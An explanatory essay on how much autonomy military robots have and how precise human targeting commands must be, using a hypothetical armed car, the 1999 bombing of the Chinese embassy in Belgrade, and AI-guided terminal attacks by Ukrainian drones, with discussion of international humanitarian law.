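# How Much Autonomy a Military Robot May Have, and How Exact the Human Command Must Be

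## A remote-controlled car given an address

An armed remote-controlled car is about the simplest military robot there is. It has wheels, a camera, a gun and a radio link, and a soldier drives it and fires the gun from a distance. Armed forces use other robots to carry supplies, watch borders, look for mines and shoot down incoming rockets, and many of these machines do part of their work with nobody at the controls. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition or benchmark for classing a machine as a fully autonomous weapon. Many definitions, though, resemble the official American one, which describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator.

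Two things about such machines vary, and they vary separately. The degree of autonomy is a matter of which functions (moving, searching, identifying, selecting, attacking) the machine performs without a human, and under what supervision. The precision of a command is a matter of how few places, objects and moments fit what the human specified. As an illustration, suppose that the soldier's car has better software than remote control needs, and that its operator, the person who activates or supervises it, can give it any of six commands:

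- A: The operator steers the car by radio and fires the gun.
- B: The operator enters an address. The car drives there, and the operator fires.
- C: The operator enters an address. The car drives there and strikes the building.
- D: The operator enters an address and describes a truck. The car drives there and strikes the truck.
- E: The operator marks out a district and sets a limit of two hours. The car strikes any military truck it finds there in that time.
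- F: The operator tells the car to stop supplies from reaching a bridge.

One vehicle could plausibly take all six commands. ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, pointed out that some weapons may be able to find, track, identify and prioritise targets and then wait only for a "go" signal. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. An inspector looking over the parked car would struggle to tell which of the six commands it could carry out.

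### What each command leaves to the machine

Under command A the operator fixes everything: the road, the place, the object and the second at which the gun fires. The software turns stick movements into wheel movements and does little else, unless the radio link breaks. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, a remotely piloted drone that loses its link flies in circles by itself or returns to base until the link comes back. So even a remote-controlled weapon may move for a while without human control. The institute also suggests that militaries might want to hand more control to software because piloting drones is stressful and takes a lot of labour, and the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep people for it.

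Under command B, the driving is no longer remote-controlled, because no person controls the wheels from one second to the next. Once the operator enters an address, the software chooses the route, the speed, the lane and the place to stop, and the operator doesn't need to pay attention during the drive. But when the car arrives, the operator looks through the camera, chooses the object and the moment, and fires, exactly as under command A.

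With command C, the strike on the building, the last human act moves to the start of the trip, when a person activates the system. It can then attack without further human action. The human has fixed the place, which identifies the target because only one building has that address. The machine chooses the route, and therefore the time of arrival, as well as the aim point and the moment of firing. The car works like an older kind of weapon, though it is slower and travels on wheels. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes guided munitions that fly to a point in space where a person knows the target to be. These include satellite-guided bombs and cruise missiles that compare the ground below with a stored map.

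Under command D, the operator fixes a place and describes an object, and the machine must now determine whether what it senses fits the description. The stored description that sensor data must match before a system attacks is called the target profile. In Scharre and Horowitz's account, some air-to-air missiles work in much the same way. The missile flies to a point, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters. The pilot must launch it so that only the intended aircraft will be in view at that moment. The human has chosen the specific target only if nothing else there matches the profile. If two green army trucks are at the address, for example, the software picks between them.

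Under Command E, the operator no longer specifies a particular truck, only a class of objects, an area and a period. The machine determines which truck to strike, on which corner, at what minute and in what order, and the operator may never learn these details. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the same division of labour, in which a human frames the selection and engagement at the outset and the weapon decides on a specific target. Such commands can also widen without being reworded. An order to strike trucks "until the battery runs out", for example, becomes broader when the battery is improved. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) lists several things that have been growing at once, including the types of target that software can identify, the number of machines that can work together, and the time and area that lighter parts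 and longer battery life allow.

Under command F, the operator specifies a purpose and a bridge. The machine decides what counts as supplies, who is carrying them, whether to hit trucks, block the road or wait, and when the job is finished. The order's wording would allow it to attack a baker's van taking food to the soldiers at the bridge. Arguably, it would also allow the machine to destroy the bridge itself, since that would stop supplies from reaching it.

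### Driving is one task, choosing targets another

In April 2015, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, spoke to diplomats in Geneva. He wanted them to ask which of a machine's tasks are autonomous, rather than whether the machine itself is. His talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), uses the example of an ordinary self-driving car that stops, goes and changes lanes on its own and might even pick the route, while a human presumably chooses the destination.

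The address given to an armed car can be just a place to park, as in command B, or the target itself, as in command C. The operator enters the same characters and the car makes the same drive in both cases, but under command B the human still has to decide what to shoot at, while under command C the human has already decided. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, sensibly treats autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting under separate headings.

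A weightier decision can be easier to automate than a minor one. Scharre (2015) judged in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that ground vehicles could not quite yet find their way through cluttered surroundings without a link to a human. But according to Scharre and Horowitz, the United States already had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s that could fly a search pattern over a general area and attack a ship nobody had picked out for it. Finding a large metal object on open water is much easier than crossing a town.

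The classification also depends on what counts as choosing a target. *Robo Wars*, a policy paper on robotic weapons, describes two options. Either a human operator controls the targeting remotely, or the operator programs the robot with a mission and the robot carries out the targeting steps without further intervention. Commands A and B fall under remote control and the other four under the programmed mission, which groups a strike on one numbered house with an open-ended order about a bridge. Scharre and Horowitz would separate the two, because they think a person who sends a weapon to a known target has selected that target, however long the weapon then travels by itself. That seems right, and it means that the absence of a human at the moment of firing is not enough to make something an autonomous weapon system. It also matters how much the command left open.

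### A precise command can be wrong

A command is accurate if what fits it is what the human meant to attack and may lawfully attack. A precise command can still be inaccurate. Command C is about as precise on place as a command can get, yet it can easily go wrong in at least three ways. The operator might enter 14 when the arms depot is at number 41. The operator might enter the right number, but the car's map is six years old and the city has since renumbered the street. Or the number and the map might both be correct, but the depot moved out last week and a family moved in. In each case, the car drives without a fault and hits exactly the building that the command picked out.

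A wrong number or an old map sends the car to a building the operator never had in mind. If a family has moved into the intended building, the car reaches the right place, but the operator no longer has any right to attack it. Better steering solves neither problem. Comparing the address with a second source before activation may reveal a wrong number or an old map. Only a fresh look at the house will reveal the family, and that observation becomes less reliable the longer the car drives.

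Long-range weapons have always had this problem. Scharre and Horowitz note that a cruise missile may fly for up to several hours, so the people who launched it may have no live, detailed view of the target just before impact. They decide based on the nature of the target and a general idea of the likely harm to civilians there. This works tolerably well for a runway, which will not change much during the flight, but much less well for a house, where people may come and go.

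A wider command can raise the share of wrong matches even when the car and its software stay the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the software correctly matches 95 out of 100 military trucks and wrongly matches 1 out of 100 civilian trucks. At the address in command D there are one military truck and three civilian ones, so the expected number of correct matches is 0.95 and the expected number of wrong ones is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. About 3% of matches are wrong. In the district in command E, ten military trucks and 500 civilian trucks drive around during the two hours, so the expected numbers are 9.5 correct matches and 500 × 0.01 = 5 wrong ones. About 34% of matches are wrong, because the sensors encounter 50 civilian trucks for every military one instead of three.

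Still, a broader command can sometimes be safer. An order to strike any tank on an empty stretch of desert within the next ten minutes is much less precise than a house number, but it may well be more accurate, because almost nothing else there could fit the description. Scharre told the Geneva meeting that autonomous weapons, if built, would most likely appear first where there are few or no civilians, such as undersea, in the air or in space.

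### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these weapons usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. In the CNAS presentation, a human is in the loop if the machine does something and then stops until a person takes a positive action. A human is on the loop if the machine does not wait but a person can step in and stop it. A human is out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

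The terms only make sense for one task at a time. Under command B, the human is in the loop for the shooting but out of the loop for the driving, or on it if there is a stop button. Scharre and Horowitz apply the terms to a single task, selecting and engaging specific targets. Suppose that under command C the radio goes dead as soon as the car leaves, so nobody can call it back. The human is out of the loop by the general definition, but in the loop by the definition for selecting targets, having decided on that building. Both descriptions are true of the same strike, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the human is in the loop. Under command E, the human is out of the loop by both definitions, or on it if the operator can watch each engagement and halt the car.

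Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, has a more basic complaint, reported by the Future of Life Institute. She says humans will always be the ones who decide to use these systems, so there is always a human in some loop, and thinking in those terms pushes the real difficulties aside. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* raises a related worry that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and yet exercise little or no judgement, if they only press a button by reflex to approve whatever strike the system recommends. Under command B, an operator on a busy night might see a red box around something on the screen and a prompt to fire for the fortieth time. That operator is in the loop by any definition, but the loop terms only identify the point at which a person could act, not what the person knows then or whether there is time to think about it.

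### Four levels, and whether automation replaces the human

*Future Unmanned System Technologies* (Haider and Catarrasi, 2016) divides the human's part more finely. It is a study for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military study centre in Germany, and carries a notice that it does not represent NATO policy. It identifies four basic levels of interaction between human and machine, illustrated here with the car.

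| Level | What the machine does | What the operator does | The car outside the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Executes only what the operator initiates | Starts every action | The operator aims and fires |
| Authorization | Recommends an action and waits | Approves it beforehand | The screen marks a truck and the operator presses "fire" |
| Override | Picks an action, announces it and goes ahead | Can abort it beforehand | The screen marks a truck and the gun fires in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
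| Supervision | Picks an action and carries it out | May learn of it during or after the event | The gun fires and a message comes up on the screen |

"Supervision" is a confusing name for the bottom row. Scharre calls a system "supervised" when a human can step in and stop it, but Haider and Catarrasi's supervisor may only find out afterwards what the system did. A reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake the weakest of the four levels for a fairly strong one.

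The study also claims that the more automated a machine is, the less human interaction it requires. It qualifies this with "typically" in one place, and includes a chart that runs from manual control at the lowest level of automation to mere supervision at the highest. The claim is not true as a general rule. A landmine has almost no automation, only a simple mechanical switch, and requires no human interaction once somebody has laid it. Scharre treats a machine's complexity and its relationship to a human controller as separate matters, and notes that a very intelligent system can still have a human in the loop. The car is another counterexample. It needs less from the human under command C than under command B, even though a cruder machine can carry out command C, which only requires it to arrive and go off, while command B requires it to find a parking place with a clear view and send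 back usable video.

Haider and Catarrasi are right in the sense that a human does not have to perform a function that a machine performs by itself. But this is close to being true by definition, and it doesn't settle how much the human has to do overall. Much of the work has to be done earlier instead. Under command A, an operator finds out who is in the street by looking at the screen a second before firing. Under command E, an operator who wants to know this must find out before activation, for every street in the district and for the next two hours. Haider and Catarrasi's rule about automation concerns what a machine needs in order to run. A lawful attack needs more than that, and their own chapters on the law set out at length what a weapon has to establish before it may attack.

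### What the human must know before activation

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, has three main rules for attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their fullest statement is in the United Nations' *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed it without ratifying it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Haider and Catarrasi hold that the three rules bind those states too, as customary law, which rests on the consistent practice of states.

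Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only the combatants and military objectives (articles 48, 51 and 52). A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Those circumstances can change after the operator activates the car, so for command C the operator needs good reason to think that the building will still be a depot when the car gets there, not just that it was one on Monday. Suspicion is not enough, because in case of doubt an attacker must presume that a house is not in military use.

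For the truck commands, D and E, the operator has to know what else in the area could match the profile. An army ambulance may look very much like an army truck, and Haider and Catarrasi list medical transports among the things the law specifically protects. Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. An order to strike any military truck in a district probably doesn't break that rule merely because it is broad, since each truck the car hits may be a lawful target and the car hits them one by one. The order does become unlawful if the profile cannot separate army trucks from other vehicles, because the weapon then strikes both without distinction. Command F is harder to defend than D or E, because an operator who cannot predict what the software will treat as supplies cannot say that the attack is aimed at anything specific.

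Proportionality (article 51 again, repeated in article 57) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To apply the rule, a person needs to estimate who will be near the target at the moment of impact, know roughly what the weapon does to people at that distance, and judge what the target is worth. Haider and Catarrasi think that, given good and timely data, a computer would calculate the effects of blast and fragments faster and more precisely than any human, and would better predict where people will have moved by the time the weapon lands. They concede that the machine must first be able to tell who is a civilian.

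They leave another gap open. Physics can determine the blast radius but not the worth of a particular truck on a particular afternoon, so calculating the harm gives only one side of the comparison. Under command D, the operator knows which truck it is and can weigh its worth in advance, but under command E, the operator has to settle on a figure for trucks in general and hope that it is right for the empty truck outside the school.

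Precautions (article 57) are the practical steps that an attacker must take. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) lists seven components, starting with constant care to spare civilians, doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and care in the choice of means. Haider and Catarrasi stress that the duty continues during the attack. If the picture is unclear, or the expected harm to civilians becomes intolerable, the attacker must suspend or abort. Under command A, the operator only has to take a finger off the trigger. If nobody can call the car back, the operator must work out before activation what would be a reason to stop, and must know whether the car's sensors could detect it. A car that recognises trucks may be unable to recognise a school bus that has pulled up beside one.

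Lawyers disagree over whether a human has to do this checking. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that article 57 requires an analysis but leaves open who or what performs it, so a weapon might one day do it as well as a person or better. He quotes the opposing view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must themselves make judgements specific to the context. The wording favours the Red Cross, at least on a plain reading. The article, as quoted by Queguiner, places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in 1977 nobody can have had software in mind. Jensen cites a reply from the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who may be right that the law's focus on humans is only a product of its history. Whichever side is right, a human has duties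 before activation under all six commands, because in each a human decides to launch the attack. Jensen's argument would change how much of the remaining work that human may leave to the car, which is very little under command C and nearly everything under command F.

Meaningful human control is the much-contested demand that humans keep real control over each use of force. In a working paper on the subject, CNAS (2015) gives a workable test of how much control is enough. Operators should have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure they are acting lawfully. Under command A, most of that information is on the screen. Under command E, there is no particular target to know about, so the operator has to compensate by knowing the weapon and the district: how often the software mistakes a delivery truck for an army truck, how many delivery trucks are in the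 area, and what happens in those streets between nine and eleven. If a market opens at ten, the operator can set the car to stop at a quarter to.

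## Belgrade, 1999: an exact address and the wrong building

A real strike resembled Command C, in which a person names a building and the weapon goes there and strikes it. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The planners had meant to hit the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought supplies for the Yugoslav military. They had its correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, in New Belgrade.

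Most of what is public about the error comes from two American accounts. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the explanation that Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the Chinese government that June. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) is the explanation that CIA director George Tenet gave a committee of Congress in July, with Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre beside him.

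### From a house number to a point on a map

A satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, not an address. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington tried to find the office on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them marked it, so the officer estimated its location.

According to Pickering, the officer started from three buildings about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti whose positions and addresses the maps did give: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that the house numbers there matched. This works only if the numbers on both streets start at the same end and rise at the same pace, with odd and even on the same sides. If one street begins a block later than its neighbour, or has a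 park where the neighbour has ten houses, the numbers no longer line up. Several of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade, and the location the officer picked was that of the Chinese embassy, in a small side street. The procurement office was some 300 metres away according to Tenet, or 440 according to Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*.

Tenet said that the US military teaches such techniques for locating distant or inaccessible points, and that they give only an approximate position. That isn't accurate enough for bombing, though it presumably is for a soldier who will later go there and look.

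The address was precise because it matched only one building, and accurate because that was the building the planners wanted. The coordinates were just as precise but inaccurate, because the one building they matched was the wrong one. A colleague rereading the order would have caught a mistyped house number, but not this error.

### Why the databases did not catch it

Analysts next searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the chosen point. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy placed it about four miles away, at the address it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building several times. Its address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and a 1997 intelligence report gave it correctly, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid,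 and that their upkeep was often the first thing cut when resources were tight.

The military had a separate "no-hit" list, but according to Pickering its compilers had not built it independently of the target database, so the old address appeared in both. The US European Command then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst at the national mapping agency had entered in the database. Tenet called this check circular. A match between the two records could not confirm that the procurement office stood there.

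Hamre told the committee that the reviewers had asked whether the target was legitimate and how to limit the harm around it. They noticed an athletic facility nearby, which was one reason the attack took place at midnight, when nobody would be using it. But nobody at the three CIA meetings about the proposal asked how the officer had found the position. Tenet said everybody assumed that somebody else would check. The agency didn't normally assemble such proposals by itself and had no written procedure for doing so.

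The numbering method wrongly placed the target at the embassy, and because the data was old, nothing flagged the mistake. Much of the press blamed an out-of-date map, which explains only the second failure.

### The officer who remembered another block

An intelligence officer who had no part in choosing targets came across the proposal by chance and suspected a mistake, because he remembered reading some years earlier that the procurement office was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at a headquarters in Naples, and that evening he found information that tended to confirm his memory. He did not yet know that the building was on a strike list, and he left for two days of training without passing the information on.

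He found that out when he got back on the afternoon of 7 May. He could not reach the man he had spoken to before, and another officer in Naples told him the aircraft was already on its way. The officers in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same directorate. Nobody at either end of the call took the matter to a senior officer.

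The attack could still have been stopped. Hamre explained that officers down the line could not order a strike but had the authority to stop one, and had done so several times during the campaign. Humans were therefore "on the loop" for as long as the bomber was in the air. They did not step in because the only man with a reason to do so had failed to make himself understood.

### Five bombs on the right coordinates

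The B-2 bomber flew from Missouri and dropped five 2,000-pound bombs at about midnight Belgrade time, killing three Chinese journalists. Pickering spoke of 20 injured embassy staff, while *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for Congress, gives 27 injured.

The bombs steered themselves to a position and could not recognise what stood there. The crew could not either, because they were flying too high and too fast at night to make out even a flag. Hamre told the committee that the hardware had worked as intended, that the pilots had done exactly what their commanders asked, and that "we destroyed the wrong thing". Good guidance may even have made matters worse, because less accurate bombs might have missed the building.

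Hamre also said that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9% of the more than 900 targets hit. We can learn very little from this figure about the cause of the error because, according to Pickering, the officer's technique was used only for this target, where it failed.

### Payment, punishment and Beijing's answer

In August 1999 the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and to the families of the dead. Dumbaugh notes that American officials called this payment "voluntary" to avoid acknowledging legal liability. In December the two governments agreed that the United States would pay a further $28 million for the embassy building, subject to a vote in Congress. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that rioters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China.

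In April 2000, the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee over the embassy bombing and penalised six others, including a senior officer and four managers, according to Swan's Voice of America report *CIA-Embassy* (2000). The six received warnings or letters of reprimand, which barred them from raises and promotions for a year. A lawyer for one of them called his client a scapegoat for the failure of a system. An employee using the pseudonym "Mitford" later sued. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports his claim that the bombing would not have happened if his boss had consulted sources with first-hand knowledge of Belgrade.

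The complaint about scapegoats is partly fair. Tenet had told Congress that he was ultimately responsible for the intelligence failure, and that he would have approved the same proposal if it had reached him, because he would have assumed that his staff had already asked the necessary questions. So the fault did not lie only with the people who approved it. Still, somebody chose a method that was unfit for bombing and sent the result on without a warning.

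China never accepted the American explanation. Its foreign minister had demanded an apology, a full investigation, prompt publication of the results and severe punishment of those responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pays Victims in Embassy Bombing* (1999) reported that Beijing found the explanation "unconvincing". China rejected it again in April 2000 after hearing about the CIA's penalties.

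Chinese state newspapers had declared within days that the bombing was deliberate and meant to punish China for opposing NATO's intervention. Pickering acknowledged that some people in China suspected that officials who thought the embassy was helping Belgrade were behind the bombing. In the West, *CIA disciplines seven officers over NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy* (2000), published by the far-left World Socialist Web Site, also raised the possibility of a planned attack and called the penalties little more than a mild reprimand.

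Pickering replied that bombing the embassy made no sense as policy, because Washington needed China's help in the UN Security Council to settle the war. He also argued that a conspiracy could not have produced errors in three separate parts of the government, some of them dating from 1997. The first argument is good against the charge that the president ordered the attack, but it doesn't rule out a rogue official. The second is weaker than it sounds, since a conspirator needed only to know about the outdated entry, not to create it. Better evidence for a mistake came from the House committee, whose staff examined the original targeting documents. The committee also interviewed the officer who had telephoned Naples and the officers who took his calls, and its chairman said it appeared to be a simple miscommunication. A mistake is the more plausible explanation, though nearly all the evidence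 for it comes from the American government.

### What the tribunal's committee concluded

In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reported on whether NATO's campaign called for criminal investigations. It had no doubt that the embassy was a civilian object and not a lawful target, but it recommended against an investigation. The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

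Both reasons shift the fault to the intelligence officials who located and reviewed the target. The committee noted the CIA's dismissal and reprimands but offered no reasoning of its own about those officials. Perhaps it thought that a blunder of this kind could not be a war crime, but it did not say so.

The committee also acknowledged that it had worked essentially from public documents and had spoken to nobody who directed or carried out the bombing. It said that it tended to assume NATO's press statements were honest, and that NATO had given only general answers to the prosecutor's office's specific questions. Its account of the Belgrade error follows the American one closely, so it cannot count as independent confirmation.

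### Which check would have caught it

An up-to-date database of embassies would have stopped this attack, as Tenet said, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's lines had crossed at a block of flats 300 metres away, a perfect list of diplomatic buildings would not have prevented the attack.

How much an observer can learn by looking at a site depends on where the observer is. Analysts looked at the site by satellite and saw an office building with no flag or seal. Hamre pointed out that very few things look like an oil refinery, but you can't tell who occupies a city office building from its appearance. A person at the front door could have identified the occupant at once, and so could the diplomats who had been inside. Tenet wanted people with first-hand knowledge of a city to sign off on targets there. Hamre agreed in principle but warned that this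 would be hard to do for every target in a big war, because the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War.

The most dependable check would have been to confirm the procurement office's position with a second, independent source. This would have exposed the error no matter which building the officer had picked by mistake. A man in the American government remembered where the office was, but he was not part of the process.

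The bombs had none of these checks. The armed car would have had none either if its operator had entered the same coordinates and told it to strike on arrival. If the operator had entered the address instead, the target would have depended on the car's map. If the map had no entry for number 2, the software might have had to estimate its location from the street numbers it did have, which is roughly what the officer did.

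The car's one advantage over a bomb is that it arrives at street level, where it could compare the street sign and door number with the address in the command. In a side street with a different name, it would have found a mismatch. But somebody would have had to include that comparison beforehand and decide that a mismatch or a missing sign was a reason to stop. Under command B, where the car drives but a person fires, the operator would probably have noticed an embassy's flag or nameplate on the screen, even if nobody had listed flags in advance.

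Hamre proposed changing the command rather than the weapon, by having target folders state how the analysts had located a target and how confident they were. Coordinates look the same whether a surveyor measured them or an officer guessed them from the numbering of the next street. In October 1999 the CIA's accountability board was still trying to establish whether one employee had told another about any uncertainty over the location, according to questions attached to the CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). If a command included a confidence level with the position, a commander could withhold the strike until someone had checked the location, and a car could stop at the corner and wait for a person to check it.

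## Drones in Ukraine: the operator picks the object

The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy flew to a position and would have hit whatever stood there. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, many attack drones fly at an object instead. The operator marks a truck or a building on the video image, and software on the drone tracks the object and steers the drone into it, even if the object moves. Engineers call this terminal guidance because the software takes over only for the last part of the flight.

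Jamming is the main reason some Ukrainian drones steer themselves to a target the operator has picked. A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio, and both armies drown out those signals with radio noise. Hills and the curve of the earth can also block the signal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal before their drones reach the target, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*.

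The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such strike, near the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses, and jamming had defeated two attempts to hit them with ordinary drones. On the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. Lipa pointed the camera at one building. His navigator checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed it was the right one. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived on its own. It lost its link on the way down, kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers.

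### What the operator decides

Until the switch, Lipa chose the object and the moment through a camera, as the car's operator does under command B. But a gun hits almost at once, while the drone still had to fly to the object, and for part of that flight nobody could send it commands.

The command is very precise because the drone pilot points at a particular truck, whereas the operator under command D describes one. The software therefore doesn't need a target profile and, at least in the simplest systems, doesn't need to identify the object as a truck. Accuracy then depends almost entirely on the pilot. The Times reporter watched a test of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, in which the pilot turned the drone's camera towards the van he was sitting in and the software briefly displayed the option to lock on to that too.

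At Borysivka, the navigator's map was a second source of the kind the Belgrade planners lacked. The navigator could use it to confirm that this was the building the surveillance crew had meant, but not who was inside. The crew had inferred that from the "signs" they saw.

The pilot can call the attack off as long as the link holds. In the NORDA test, the drone dived at a moving car repeatedly, and the pilot took back control at the last moment each time. In the usual jargon, he was "on the loop". Once enemy jamming or a hill cuts the link, the human is out of the loop, and the pilot cannot choose when this happens.

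### What can change after the link fails

Suppose the marked truck drives behind a barn and two trucks come out on the other side. The software has to follow one of them, and it may follow the wrong one. It could also switch to a similar vehicle that passes close to the marked one. In either case, the drone would hit a vehicle that no person chose.

A civilian may also walk up to the truck, or its crew may climb out with their hands up. In either case, the tracking works perfectly, but the drone continues an attack that the pilot would have stopped. Programming the drone to break off when it loses sight of its object would help with the barn but not with the civilian, because software that follows the shape of a truck does not react to a person standing next to it. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, who says the software compares camera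 images with stored examples but does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

Sometimes people can watch a strike but cannot intervene. A second drone filmed the end of the Borysivka strike. If a villager had come round the corner of the warehouse, the second drone's crew might have seen them, but Lipa could not have turned the Bumblebee away.

It is hard to say how often trackers fail. The Times points out that the NORDA test was easy, with slow speeds, daylight, no branches or power lines, and a single car with no other traffic. Bohdan, a front-line pilot whose unit had tried such systems, told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "still raw" and handled moving targets poorly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. That was one unit's experience with earlier software, and the products have improved since.

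### How often guided drones hit

The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Breaking Defense (2025) reported her estimate that remotely piloted drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time and drones with an autonomous final approach 70–80%. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, that most units hit 30–50% of the time and only new pilots did as badly as 10%. He predicted about 80% with AI. Guidance would roughly double the hit rate on his figures and multiply it by at least 3.5 on Bondar's.

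The makers' own numbers are similar. The Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of over 70% comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026).

These percentages depend heavily on which drones are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 42 of those hit. The maker can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 70%, since 42 is 70% of 60, but a commander who expects 70 hits from 100 launches will get only 42.

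Officers who work with these weapons told the Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. Bondar may also be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because the software will outperform any pilot whose screen has gone blank, even if a good pilot with a clear picture may well outperform the software.

The closest thing to a public test is a Ukrainian one from September 2026. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that seven makers each had up to three attempts. A drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Two hits out of three were enough to pass, and six makers passed.

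That is good evidence that the technology can hit a moving vehicle, but weak evidence for any particular hit rate. If a drone hits with probability p and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing, with at least two hits in three, is 3p² − 2p³. A drone that hits half the time therefore has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has about a 78% chance. The exercise involved at most 21 attempts. The published scenario also has only one vehicle and scores only hits, so a tracker that jumps between similar trucks could have passed.

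The ministry added that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it didn't give a starting number. A tenfold rise would mean 5,000 strikes if the starting number was 500, and 500,000 if it was 50,000. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* reports that drones hit over a million targets that year. Units earn points towards new equipment for each verified strike. The verification gives the total some support, but the points give units a reason to claim every hit they can.

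### How many there are and how far they fly alone

Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-guided drones, or about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, but said the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million drones. It probably fell well short, since the Times still found drones under full human control "far more abundant" at the end of that year. By then, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules.

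In 2026 the technology spread to drones with a much longer range. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet comes from the same company as the Bumblebee and flies more than 200 kilometres. The claims about the number used and the AI guidance both rest on a single unnamed defence source.

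The distance that a drone can cover after the pilot marks the target has also grown. NORDA's early modules managed 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 the company reported 2,000. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes similar growth, from 300 metres to between one and two kilometres. The Times reporter saw drones dive successfully at a car from less than a mile away, which makes NORDA's figure believable for an empty field in daylight. The ministry's test required only a quarter of that figure.

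### Drones said to choose their own targets

Weapons that search an area for a type of target existed before the war in Ukraine. It is much harder to establish whether Ukraine or Russia now uses them in the war than whether they use terminal guidance.

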